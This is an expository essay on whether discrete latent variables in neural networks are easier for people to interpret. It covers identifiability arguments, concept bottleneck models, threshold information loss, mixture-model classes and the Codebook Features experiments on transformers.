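# Discrete Latent Variables, Interpretability and Misplaced Trust

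## Discrete latent variables and the claim that they are easier to read

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model infers from data. The idea is older than neural networks. Factor analysis, a standard statistical method, explains a set of measurements with a few hidden continuous quantities. Its discrete counterpart, the mixture model, sorts each observation into one of a fixed number of hidden groups. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) uses the term broadly, for anything that captures a relevant property of a data point and can be inferred from it without being observed. The paper excludes arbitrary hidden layers, because the modeller intends a latent variable to capture one particular aspect of the data.

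Handwritten digits are the usual example. Which digit a picture shows has ten possible values, so a variable for it is discrete, meaning that it has a finite set of values. (A discrete variable with two values is binary.) The slant of the writing can fall anywhere in a range, so a variable for it is continuous. In *Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations*, Dupont (2018) trained a variational autoencoder with one ten-valued variable and ten continuous ones, without using labels. In this kind of model, an encoder network turns each picture into values of the latent variables, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from those values alone. After training, changing the ten-valued variable changed the digit in the rebuilt picture, while changing various continuous variables changed the slant, the width and the thickness of the strokes. Purely continuous versions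 failed to separate digit type from the rest over a large range of settings. *Characterizing Continuous and Discrete Hybrid Latent Spaces for Structural Connectomes* (2025) repeated the experiment with only three continuous variables, and again the discrete variable controlled the digit and the continuous ones controlled the style.

The example favors discrete variables a little, because digits come in ten kinds. When Dupont trained a similar model on photographs of celebrities, the ten-valued variable corresponded to different facial identities, and Dupont concedes that facial identity may not be discrete. Even with digits, the model did not always separate similar ones, such as 5 and 8. The trained model also supplies only a value, such as the seventh of ten. Somebody has to look at the pictures that go with that value and see that they are all 3s before the variable means anything to a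 reader.

### Three forms of discrete variable

The evidence on whether people can read discrete latent variables comes from three different designs. The simplest uses sampled binary variables. The encoder computes a probability for each variable and draws a 0 or a 1 with that probability, and the decoder receives only the draws. Dong, Mnih and Tucker (2020), in *DisARM*, trained networks with 200 such variables on small images of digits, clothes and handwritten characters. Each variable has only two values, but the 200 together have about 10^60 joint settings, and the training doesn't give any variable a name.

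A codebook is a list of K vectors, called codes, that the network learns during training. The encoder produces a vector, the model finds the code nearest to it, and the decoder receives that code instead of the encoder's vector, so all that gets through is one choice out of K. The method comes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), which applied it to images, speech and video. *Discrete Latent Variable Representations for Low-Resource Text Classification* (Jin, Wiseman and colleagues, 2020) tried it on text, along with other ways of obtaining discrete variables. One of the paper's models turns a sentence about a 1986 Australian film and its director into the four whole numbers 90, 114, 30 and 111. In another setting, each document becomes four numbers with 256 possible values each. A whole news item then takes up 32 bits, as much as a computer ordinarily uses to store a single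 continuous value. The record is short, but nobody can read it without further work, because 114 has no meaning until someone has collected the texts that share it.

A concept bottleneck model has a layer, the bottleneck, through which information must pass to reach the output. The modeller trains each unit of that layer to match a concept that people have named in advance. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one such model for knee x-rays. One part of the network, g, predicts ten clinical findings from the image x, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another part, f, predicts the severity of arthritis from those findings alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)). A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact of the image can correct that entry, and the model recomputes the severity. Changing an internal value to see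 how the output changes is called an intervention, and the main attraction of these models is that they allow it. The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did about as well as an ordinary network or slightly better. On a second task, identifying bird species by first predicting 112 yes-or-no attributes, the best of them got 19.9 per cent of test photographs wrong, against 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

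A concept with a yes-or-no name can still be a continuous variable. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) distinguish hard concepts from soft ones in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A network that looks for bone spurs might first compute a probability of 0.7. With soft concepts, the model passes 0.7 to the part that predicts the answer. With hard concepts, it compares 0.7 with a threshold and passes a 1, as it would for a probability of 0.99. A concept with several categories, such as wing colour, can be handled the same way by turning its k categories into k yes-or-no concepts, which is the convention in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Only hard concepts are strictly discrete. In the bird experiment, two of the three training methods that Koh and colleagues compared feed continuous scores to the final predictor, so the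 best-known bottleneck models are largely soft. The difference matters because a soft score can carry leakage, which is information beyond what the concept's name covers.

Discreteness also makes training harder. Networks are trained with gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each parameter would change the error. Niculae and colleagues give the example of a single coin flip, where a variable z is 1 when a score s is above zero and 0 when it is below. Almost everywhere, a tiny change in s leaves z the same, so the derivative is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters that produce s. To get around this, continuous relaxations, such as the Gumbel-Softmax method, let z take intermediate values during training. Surrogate gradients, such as the straight-through method, keep the discrete choice but replace the zero derivative with a made-up nonzero one. Probabilistic estimators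 treat z as random and use samples to estimate how the expected error would change. REINFORCE is the classic example, and DisARM is a less noisy estimator for binary variables. Correia, Niculae and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Marginalization of Discrete and Structured Latent Variables via Sparsity*, avoid sampling by giving most values of z a probability of exactly zero and summing over the few that remain.

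### The DisARM statement

Researchers put up with this trouble partly because discrete variables take little space and partly because they expect to be able to interpret them. The DisARM paper says in its closing passage on broader impacts that discrete latent variables "tend to be easier to interpret than continuous latent variables". It adds that people usually consider interpretability a good thing, but that interpretable systems "only give a partial view of a complex system" and, without careful use and proper presentation, may give the user "a misplaced sense of trust".

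The paper tests none of this. Its experiments measure how noisy the DisARM gradient estimate is compared with rival estimates, and how well the trained networks fit their images, using a lower bound on the likelihood. DisARM beat its direct predecessor, ARM, on these measures throughout. Dong and colleagues do not report trying to find out what any of the 200 variables stood for. They trained no model with continuous latent variables for comparison, and no users took part. Anyone who cites the DisARM paper for the benefit or the danger is therefore citing an opinion. It would be unfair to fault Dong and colleagues for not testing these claims, since an impact statement is a place for conjecture. Correia and colleagues call the discussion in theirs "predominantly speculative".

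The belief that discrete latent variables are easier to interpret was common. In the same year, Jin and colleagues gave greater interpretability as a reason for interest in them, without qualification in their abstract and with an "arguably" in their introduction. They then tested their representations as inputs to text classifiers and as a way to find similar documents. To assess interpretability, they looked through some of the clusters and found that these followed topics. For example, documents with the value 65 on the first variable were about technology. This is some evidence that the representations are interpretable, but not that they are more interpretable than continuous ones, because Jin and colleagues didn't inspect a continuous model in the same way. Correia and colleagues credit discrete variables with superior explanatory power "in some cases", citing two earlier papers, and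 later say they believe the representations are often more interpretable and intuitive. Their three experiments instead measured classification accuracy, success in a communication game between two networks, and fit to images.

Correia and colleagues shared some of the worry. They wrote that when a latent variable model informs decisions that affect lives, the people deciding may have an incomplete view of the correlations in the data. They added that a method like theirs, which sets many probabilities to zero, might make this worse by disregarding some groups of observations, though they did not know how often that happens.

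The claim about readability is still current. Jeffares and Liu (2025), in *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, note that discrete latent spaces have grown in popularity, and recent papers defend them on different grounds. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) argues from identifiability, which is whether the data and the model's assumptions determine the latent variables, apart from harmless relabelling. It concludes that discrete variables have more stable meanings. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) emphasizes the advantage of a finite vocabulary. The sequence of symbols is a complete record of what passed through the bottleneck, and an auditor can count the symbols and correlate them with outside facts. Such a record suits statistical analysis, but a variable with a stable meaning and a countable record could still be unintelligible to people.

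*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a model that reasons in discrete codes instead of written-out steps. An auxiliary decoder turns the codes back into text, which is closer to reading in the ordinary sense, and the paper's case for interpretability rests on worked examples of this text. The text follows the correct mathematical steps, though it occasionally has "Ethan" where the original had "Eliza", or miles instead of meters. The paper treats these slips as inconsequential, and for the arithmetic they probably are. But they are also a reminder that people are reading the decoder's output. A handful of good examples cannot rule out that a fluent decoder is producing sensible-looking steps from codes that determine them only loosely.

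### Reading, faithfulness and reliance

The few sentences in the DisARM paper conflate three questions that need different evidence. Can people tell what the variable stands for? Does the variable account for what the model does? And does reading it lead people to rely on the model when they should?

Suppose a navigation app tells a driver to leave the motorway and shows an on/off icon for a traffic jam ahead. The icon is easy to read, but it may not explain the detour. Even if there really is a jam, the app may have picked the exit because its map has the wrong speed limit for the motorway, or because a chain of petrol stations pays to have drivers sent past. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produces the output. An engineer could test the icon's faithfulness with an intervention, by switching the jam off inside the app, keeping everything else the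 same, and seeing whether the route changes.

Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) points out that explanations can easily be plausible without being faithful when they come from a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. Nothing ties the generator's text to the model's computation. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for that judge. Faithfulness is difficult to check because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language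 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the conclusions can vary by task and model.

In a concept bottleneck model, the output depends on the input only through the concept layer, but this doesn't guarantee that the number in the bone-spur slot is about bone spurs. This matters for interventions, because Koh and colleagues would not expect correcting the concepts to give meaningful results if the model predicts them badly. The "partial view" in the DisARM paper is a further difficulty even when the readable part is accurate, since that part may show only one of many reasons for the output.

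Trust, in this example, is the confidence the driver would say she has in the app if someone asked. Reliance is her act of taking the exit. A driver may think the app is useless and follow it anyway because she doesn't know the area. Over-reliance is following the app when it is wrong, for instance off a clear motorway and onto a closed road. Dong and colleagues write of a sense of trust, but the harm they have in mind would come through over-reliance. Drivers can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring the app when it is right and sitting in the jam. So if the icon makes drivers follow the app more often, that alone doesn't show whether it helps or harms them. To find out, an experimenter has to include trips on which the app is wrong and count how many drivers take the exit on those trips.

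## Theoretical arguments for and against discreteness

Whether people can tell what a variable stands for is partly a mathematical question, and there are four arguments that discreteness helps. First, people can list a discrete variable's states. Second, they can name each one. Third, the variable can carry only a limited amount of information. Fourth, when a binary variable is off, the thing it stands for is absent, whereas a continuous value of 0.03 might mean that a trace of it is present. Each argument is partly true but depends on something besides discreteness.

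### Listing, naming, capacity and absence

Ten binary variables have 2^10, or 1,024, joint states, and a patient person could look at example pictures for every one. Twenty variables have over a million, and listing every state soon becomes impractical even for computers. In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, the exact fitting algorithm would have to sum over all 2^K states of K binary variables, so the paper uses random sampling instead. People can avoid this growth only by interpreting the variables one at a time, so that ten variables have just twenty values to learn. But this works only if each variable means the same thing whatever the values of the others, which a finite number of states doesn't guarantee.

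Naming latent variables can work well. In *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, Lee and Gu (2025) fitted three binary variables to students' right and wrong answers on 17 fraction problems. They used the fitted model to see which problems depended on each variable, then named the variables after the skills those problems required: finding a common denominator, writing an integer as a fraction, and subtracting integers. The first three problems, such as 3/4 − 3/8, depended only on the common-denominator variable. Continuous variables can also have names, such as "slant", but with a discrete variable each value can have a name too, such as "has mastered this skill" and "has not". Those names are only as good as the assumption that students fall into two groups.

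The capacity argument is the most solid of the four. A variable with K values carries at most log₂ K bits, so a choice among eight codes carries at most 3 bits, and n binary variables carry at most n. They reach the limit only if all states are equally common. A binary variable that is on for one input in ten carries about 0.47 bits. A real number has no such limit in principle, since its digits could encode any amount of data. The limit helps with concerns about leakage, because one bit can hold little hidden information. However, it restricts the amount of information and not its content, so one bit can record whether a knee has a bone spur or whether the x-ray has an odd number of dark pixels.

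Noise also limits how much information a continuous variable can carry. A variational autoencoder adds random noise to each continuous latent variable before the decoder receives it. If the noise is normally distributed and the signal has 15 times its variance, each value can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits. A modeller can therefore limit capacity without using discrete variables.

A value of 0 in a binary latent variable does not necessarily mean that a feature is absent, because a model can use 0 and 1 either way round. If someone swaps the two values and adjusts the rest of the model to match, the predictions stay the same, and Lee and Gu treat this as a basic ambiguity of such models. An unsupervised variable that tracks bone spurs might be 1 for healthy knees. Ruling this out requires a further assumption, such as monotonicity, which here means that setting a variable to 1 makes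 the observed responses more likely. Even then, 0 need not mean that anything is missing. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* reports an experiment on images of balls and a seesaw in which one binary variable corresponded to whether a ball was up or down, so the ball was present at both values.

### Continuous values have no fixed scale

The main theoretical case for discrete variables rests on identifiability. Suppose a model produces an observation X from a latent variable Z by means of a decoder f, plus some noise ε. Take any invertible function ξ, meaning one that a second function ξ⁻¹ can undo. Then

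X = f(Z) + ε = (f ∘ ξ⁻¹)(ξ(Z)) + ε.

The right-hand side describes a model with latent variable ξ(Z) and a decoder that undoes ξ and then applies f, so its output is the same. For example, if z is the slant of a handwritten digit, a second model could use w = 2z + 5, with a decoder that subtracts 5 and halves the result before drawing. A digit with z = 1.3 in the first model has w = 7.6 in the second, and both models draw it identically, so the value 1.3 has no fixed meaning.

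Models usually also assume a distribution for z, most often the standard normal. This rules out replacing z with 2z + 5, which has the wrong mean and spread, but it permits other replacements. For example, suppose slant and width are independent standard normal variables, plotted as the two axes of a graph. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and standard normal, but each is a blend of slant and width.

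With further assumptions, researchers can often prove that such blends are impossible. But *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* explains that the results for continuous variables typically still allow each variable's scale to change. The paper concludes that specific numerical values cannot have a stable meaning even in identifiable continuous models, and that a cutoff such as "slanted means above 1.3" changes with the scale.

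The conclusion is correct, but the arbitrary scale is only a minor problem for reading a single model. Temperature scales are arbitrary too, and people can read both Celsius and Fahrenheit. A continuous, invertible change of scale either preserves the order of the values or reverses all of it, so a reader can still learn that one digit slants more than another. The scale is also fixed once training has finished, so someone can look at the pictures that the decoder produces at a value such as 1.3 and label the scale accordingly. The arbitrary scale is a real problem when comparing two separately trained models, because their scales may differ.

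### Two fair bits

The only invertible functions on a finite set of states are those that reorder the states. Applying them to a discrete model's latent variables therefore produces finitely many equivalent models, whereas a continuous model has infinitely many. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* describes this as discrete variables having smaller equivalence classes, which are sets of models that fit the data equally well.

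A finite set of interpretations can still contain bad ones. Suppose a collection of pictures shows circles and squares, each red or blue, with all four combinations equally common. Let b1 be 0 for a circle and 1 for a square, and let b2 be 0 for red and 1 for blue. The two bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their four states can be relabelled in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Only 8 of these keep shape and colour in separate variables. They come from choosing the order of the two variables and whether to swap 0 and 1 in each. The other 16 mix shape with colour. One of them replaces b2 with "b1 XOR b2", which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1.

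| Picture | b1 | b2 | b1 XOR b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A flexible decoder that receives b1 and the new variable, c, can work out the colour, b2, because b2 = b1 XOR c. This decoder draws the same pictures as the original, equally often, so no amount of data will favour one model over the other. Requiring the latent variables to be independent does not help, since c is a fair bit and is independent of b1. A reader who collects the pictures with c = 1 will find blue circles and red squares and will struggle to name what they have in common.

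The replacement also changes the effect of b1, even though b1 still matches the shape in every picture. For a red circle, b1 and c are both 0. Changing b1 to 1 while leaving c alone makes the decoder draw a blue square, whereas the same change to the original variables would have produced a red square. So a variable can match a nameable property perfectly and still affect other properties when somebody changes it.

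This example depends on the bits being fair. Yeredor (2010), in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*, proves that b1 XOR b2 is independent of b1 exactly when b2 is fair, assuming that b1 varies. If only 30 per cent of the pictures of each shape were blue, c would be 1 for 30 per cent of circles and 70 per cent of squares, so a model that requires independent variables would exclude it. If two independent bits are both unfair, the same requirement excludes all 16 mixed relabelings. More generally, Yeredor shows that when the observations are reversible XOR mixtures of independent binary sources, one can recover the sources if and only if none of them is fair. Normal distributions cause a similar problem for continuous variables, because rotating the axes can leave the joint distribution unchanged.

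This is awkward for the capacity argument, because a binary variable carries the most information, one full bit, when it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Encouraging a network to use its bits fully therefore pushes it towards the case in which independence cannot separate them.

### The assumptions that fix meaning

Discreteness alone does not exclude the XOR variable, so a structural assumption is needed. One candidate is sparsity, a preference for few links between latent and observed variables. The original bits give two links, because shape depends only on b1 and colour only on b2. Replacing b2 with c gives three, because colour then depends on both b1 and c, so a sparse model recovers shape and colour. Another option is an additive decoder, which can only sum the separate effects of the latent variables. It cannot produce colour from b1 and c, because b2 = b1 + c − 2·b1·c and the last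 term is a product of the two variables.

Either assumption may be false for the data. If each picture also came with a tag that was 1 for blue circles and red squares, the original bits would need four links to account for shape, colour and tag. b1 and c would also need four, so sparsity would no longer favour either pair.

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* turns assumptions of this sort into a theorem about K binary latent variables that may also influence one another. The proof removes the rival models in stages. It first shows that any rival with the same observed distribution must be a relabeling of the 2^K states. Conditions on the links then remove every relabeling that mixes variables. Finally, monotonicity prevents anyone from swapping 0 and 1, so that only the order of the variables remains free. The number of candidates at each stage is easy to calculate:

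| Binary variables | States | All relabelings | Relabelings that keep variables separate | Left after fixing 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | 48 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | a number with 2,640 digits | 3,715,891,200 | 3,628,800 |

The billions of relabelings that remain for ten variables are harmless, because each only reorders the variables or swaps their values. The reduction from 24 to 8 is what matters for readability, and it comes from the conditions on the links.

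Those conditions are fairly demanding. Every combination of latent values must have some chance of occurring. There must be at least 2K + 1 observed variables, and each latent variable must affect at least three of them. Under the subset condition, the set of observed variables that one latent variable affects may not contain the whole set that another affects. An observed variable must also respond more strongly when all its causes are on than when any of them is off. Even then the theorem is "generic", meaning that it can fail for a negligible set of parameter values. It also assumes that K and the exact distribution of the data are known.

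The supplement to *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* gives an example of a model that violates the subset condition. The model has four latent and twelve observed variables, and everything that depends on latent variable 3 also depends on latent variable 1. One can flip variable 3 whenever variable 1 is off and adjust the rest of the model so that the distribution of observations stays exactly the same. This version of the XOR trick works even under the monotonicity assumption.

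Lee and Gu's result for binary latent variables holds without exception and assumes no formula for how latent variables produce observations. Many earlier results required each latent variable to have two or three observed variables that depended on it alone. Lee and Gu instead require two groups of observed variables with a triangular pattern of links. In each group, the first observed variable depends on only one latent variable. Each later one must depend on a new latent variable and may also depend on those already introduced, until all K have appeared. Each latent variable must also influence at least one of the remaining observed variables, and the subset condition must hold.

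They also prove that, without further assumptions, the subset condition is necessary, and that when the observed variables are categorical, each latent variable needs at least three of them. In one of their examples, two independent latent variables are each on 40 per cent of the time, and their links to the observed variables violate the subset condition. A rival model fits the same data, but its second variable is on 60 per cent of the time when the first is on and 40 per cent otherwise. If the variables were two skills, a researcher could not tell from the data whether the skills were related.

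Lee and Gu tested the conditions in simulations with three latent and eight observed variables. When the conditions held, the average number of wrong links, out of a possible 24, fell from 1.90 with 1,000 samples to 1.48 with 10,000. When one latent variable had only two observed effects, the average stayed at about 4 regardless of sample size. These results are good evidence that more data will not fix a failure of identifiability. They are weaker evidence that a model starting from random values would find the right variables, because the fitting procedure started from a blend of 70 per cent true parameters and 30 per cent noise.

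An ordinary image decoder with hidden layers violates the subset condition because it connects every latent variable to every pixel, so they all have the same list of effects. For such a network, these theorems give no reason to expect readable bits. They do support the narrower claim that, once some structural assumption has separated the variables, a reader only has to name the values of discrete variables but has to work out a scale for continuous ones.

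### What a threshold discards

Discrete variables also lose information when the underlying quantity is graded. A threshold at 0.5 separates 0.49 from 0.51 but treats 0.51 and 0.99 as the same. Medical statisticians know this problem well because clinical researchers often split measurements such as age into "high" and "low". *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) argues that this simplicity has serious drawbacks. Splitting a normally distributed predictor at the median reduces the efficiency of the analysis to 65 per cent, which is equivalent to discarding about a third of the patients. For an exponentially distributed predictor, the figure is 48 per cent.

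Royston and colleagues' main example is a trial of the drug azathioprine in 207 patients with a chronic liver disease. A model that split age and bilirubin (a blood measurement) at their medians explained 46.5 per cent of the variation in survival, by their measure, while one that kept them continuous explained 60.8 per cent. The split also made the drug look less effective. The treatment groups happened to differ somewhat in bilirubin, so the analysis had to adjust for it. With bilirubin split at the median, the estimated death rate on the drug was 0.76 times that on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant, whereas with bilirubin continuous the ratio was 0.61 and the difference was significant.

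Choosing the threshold from the data did not solve the problem. Royston and colleagues split the patients into random halves 50 times and searched each half for the best age for separating young from old. In 41 of the 50 splits, the best age was about 52 in one half and about 65 in the other, so a patient of 60 would be classed as old using the first half and young using the second.

Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, say that the loss of information can be quite small with four or five groups instead of two. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)*, a guide for researchers, notes that categories are also easy to communicate and can correspond to stages of a disease or to decisions about treatment. But many researchers do not seem to weigh these advantages against the loss of information. According to the review *Poor handling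 of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, 67 of 118 studies put at least one continuous predictor into categories, and 56 of those 67 gave no rationale.

These figures do not carry over directly to neural networks. Bilirubin varies by degree, but a score of 0.7 for a bone spur may express uncertainty about whether the spur is there, and a threshold would then discard that uncertainty rather than information about severity. A network can also use several binary variables to represent one graded quantity. Three bits can record eight degrees of slant, but in ordinary binary notation the last bit switches on and off as the slant increases, so nobody could name what it means on its own. Seven variables that each showed whether the slant exceeds a different threshold would be readable but strongly correlated, so a model that favours independent variables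 would be less likely to learn them.

Royston and colleagues recommend keeping the inputs continuous and categorising only the final risk score. In the liver study this gave four groups of patients, whose chances of surviving three years ranged from about 25 to about 90 per cent. The obvious equivalent for a concept bottleneck model would be to pass scores to the final predictor and show the user a yes or a no, which is coarser than what the model used. The predictions would be more accurate, but the explanation would be less faithful.

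### Fitted classes and real groups

People may also take the categories of a discrete model for divisions in the world. Psychologists have long seen this with growth mixture models, which sort people into latent classes by how they change over time, such as children whose reading improves slowly or quickly. These models can find several classes in a population that has only one group. Incomes illustrate why. They have a long upper tail, which a single symmetrical bell curve fits badly. Two bell curves fit better, so the usual statistics favour a model with an "ordinary" class and a "rich" class even if incomes vary smoothly with no gap anywhere. The second class results from the assumption that incomes within a class follow a bell curve. Researchers who then estimate relationships within the classes can find spurious ones and miss real ones.

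Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) discuss models in which the classes can approximate a continuous distribution, much as the bars of a histogram do. Classes used this way need not be distinct kinds of people. Yet they write that researchers often want to interpret the classes as true subpopulations, "where nature's joints have been carved". A good fit cannot justify this interpretation, because classes that only approximate a continuous distribution would also fit well. Better evidence would come from outside the model, for instance if members of one class responded to a treatment and those of the other did not, with a sharp change at the boundary.

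Estimation can also go wrong. If a class in a mixture model is almost empty, the data provide almost no information about that class's characteristics. *Bayesian identification and estimation of growth mixture models* (2025) traces erratic behaviour in a standard family of fitting algorithms to what it calls degenerate nonidentifiability. As in the XOR example, stronger assumptions helped. Replacing vague default assumptions with more informative ones reduced the problems in the paper's simulations.

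A codebook can lead to the same mistake, because assigning points to their nearest code divides any cloud of points, even one without gaps. *Probing the Latent World* attached eight codes to a trained video model and compared pairs of contrasting actions. The mix of codes differed between the actions in each pair more than chance would explain. But knowing the code gave at most 0.117 bits about which action was on screen, and the paper describes the differences as graded rather than categorical. The experimenter chose to use eight codes, and the video model's own representation of these actions seems to have been continuous.

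## Inspections of learned codes in trained networks

Theory does not establish whether a network with discrete variables will learn ones that people can name, because that depends on what else constrains the network. Several groups have therefore trained such networks and examined what the codes respond to. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) reports the most encouraging results, and a study of a game-playing agent reports the most discouraging.

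### How codebook features work

Tamkin and colleagues worked with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes the result. Heads and blocks output vectors of continuous numbers, in which no feature is ever fully off. Tamkin and colleagues took trained transformers, put a codebook on the output of every head, every MLP block or both, and trained the whole network further.

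Let a be one of these output vectors and let cᵢ be one of the codes. The model first computes the cosine similarity of a to every code:

sim(a, cᵢ) = (a · cᵢ) / (|a| |cᵢ|).

This similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The model picks the k codes with the highest similarity, adds them together and passes on the sum instead of a. If k is 2 and the closest codes are numbers 17 and 803, the later layers receive c₁₇ + c₈₀₃, and any other information in a is lost. With 10,000 codes, picking one transmits at most 14 bits and picking eight transmits at most 91, whereas an ordinary vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each holds 16,384 bits.

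To train through this discrete step, Tamkin and colleagues use the straight-through method, sending gradients to the codes that the model picked and none to the rest. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_LM + λ L_MSE, with λ = 1.

L_LM is the usual loss for language models, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. L_MSE is the mean squared difference between a and the sum of the picked codes. Without L_MSE, the codes can keep growing in length, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. The gradient of L_MSE moves the codes towards a without moving a towards the codes, which Tamkin and colleagues found important for preserving the network's abilities.

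The further training changes the network a great deal. Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to the attention heads of a 24-layer language model. The model predicted about 46 per cent of next tokens correctly when they trained the network along with the codes, but 31 per cent when they froze the original network and trained only the codes. As they acknowledge, the fully trained version is a new network that has adapted to its codebooks. What people learn from its codes may therefore not hold for the original.

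### A test with known states

To check whether codes correspond to real features, Tamkin and colleagues built an artificial system whose hidden structure they knew. It has 100 numbered states, and from each state it can move to ten others with equal probability. The transformer receives the states as single digits, so the sequence 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, and the model has to infer which digits belong together. The model they studied has four layers, with a codebook on every head and every MLP block and k = 1.

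In the later MLP blocks, they found codes that respond to a single state. One, number 2543 in its codebook, responds to the 0 in state 40. Other codes respond to a particular digit after a particular state, and there are 686 such combinations. Each MLP block has only 128 neurons (single numbers in its vector), so the original network could not have a separate neuron for every combination. It would have to represent them as overlapping patterns across neurons, which researchers call superposition. The codebook assigns many of these patterns to separate codes.

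Tamkin and colleagues then treated the codes as detectors of states. A detector's precision is the share of its responses that are correct, and its recall is the share of the state's appearances that it detects. For each code, they set each neuron's threshold to match the code's recall, then selected the neuron with the highest precision. The codes averaged 97.1 per cent precision and the best neurons 70.5 per cent. This is one of the few direct comparisons between discrete and continuous units, but single neurons are a weak baseline, since a weighted combination of neurons might have detected the states much better.

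Swapping codes gave stronger evidence. In 500 random trials, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active codes with codes for a different state and compared the model's next prediction with the one it would make in that state. Changing the codes in all the MLP blocks moved the prediction almost entirely to the new state. Changing a single MLP block, or all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. The codes therefore affect the output, but the network stores the state in several places, and a code for state 40 in one layer reveals only one of them.

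Other codes were less clear. Some responded to every state beginning with the same digit, which does not help predict the next state, and others showed no pattern that Tamkin and colleagues could see. In later layers, several states often shared a code, and these states tended to lead to similar next digits. Sharing was unavoidable in the last MLP block, where only 247 of the 10,000 codes were ever active. Codes there probably reflect what the model is about to predict more than its current state. Naming such a code by the inputs that trigger it will therefore produce a confusing list, even though the code has a sensible function.

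### The price in accuracy

The model with these readable codes is not a good model of the system. Tamkin and colleagues had each model generate sequences and counted how many of its moves were possible:

| Where the codebooks are | Codes picked at a time (k) | Valid moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.77% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.39% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 63.65% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 76.32% |
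| Heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 91.53% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 95.82% |

The precision figures and the code swaps come from the model in the third row, which makes an impossible move more than a third of the time. It has still learned a lot, since a random guess would be valid only one time in ten. Its accuracy on the next digit reflects little of this error, falling only from 46.36 to 45.27 per cent, because even a perfect model has to guess which of the ten possible states comes next.

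With k = 128 the model recovers nearly all its accuracy, but a reader must then interpret 128 active codes at every head and block. The model picks these from 20,000 codes, and that choice can transmit about 1,100 bits, compared with 14 for one code out of 10,000. Each code is still either on or off, but the combination is much harder to understand. Tamkin and colleagues analysed only the k = 1 model in detail, so they did not show that the codes stay readable when the model is accurate.

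The same trade-off appears in their largest language model, which has 410 million parameters and was trained further on Wikipedia articles. Without codebooks its loss was 2.41, about as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely tokens. With codebooks on the attention heads and k = 8, the loss rose to 2.74, equivalent to about 15 tokens. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters reached 2.72, so adding the codebooks raised the loss about as much as using a model less than half the size. Raising k to 64 brought the loss down to 2.55. With codebooks on the MLP blocks, the loss was 3.03 at k = 100. It fell to 2.57 when Tamkin and colleagues split each vector into 16 parts with separate codebooks.

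The analysis used the version with k = 8 on the attention heads. It contains codes for months after a preposition, for years in the 2000s and for names beginning with B. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting responded to "the" but not to the word "quarrel" beside it, so a reader needs to see the surrounding text as well as the words that trigger a code.

These codes were also better detectors than neurons, with average precision more than 30 per cent higher. But Tamkin and colleagues first picked codes that seemed to have simple meanings, then wrote text-matching rules for those meanings and measured how well neurons matched the rules. They concede that this may slightly favour the codes. Because of this selection, the result also applies only to the readable codes.

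Forcing topic codes to be active changed what the language model wrote. Normally 7.5 per cent of its passages contained words that Tamkin and colleagues had listed as signs of football. When they filled eight attention heads with football codes, 95 per cent did, and a passage beginning "The war was fought" turned into one about an American football league. The codes still capture only part of the model's computation, because its MLP blocks remain continuous and nothing they compute appears in the codes.

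### A small codebook for each dimension

Training can move each vector in an ordinary codebook independently of the others. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, by Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, instead gives each latent variable its own list of ten learned numbers. The encoder outputs one continuous number per variable, and the model rounds it to the nearest number on that variable's list. With 18 variables, 180 learned numbers produce 10¹⁸ possible combinations. If training changes one of the numbers, it changes every combination that contains it, which encourages the decoder to treat that number the same way wherever it occurs.

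The other ingredient is unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights in the encoder and decoder. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the simplest way to generate the pictures from such a grid will be close to the true one. Weight decay pushes the network towards simple solutions.

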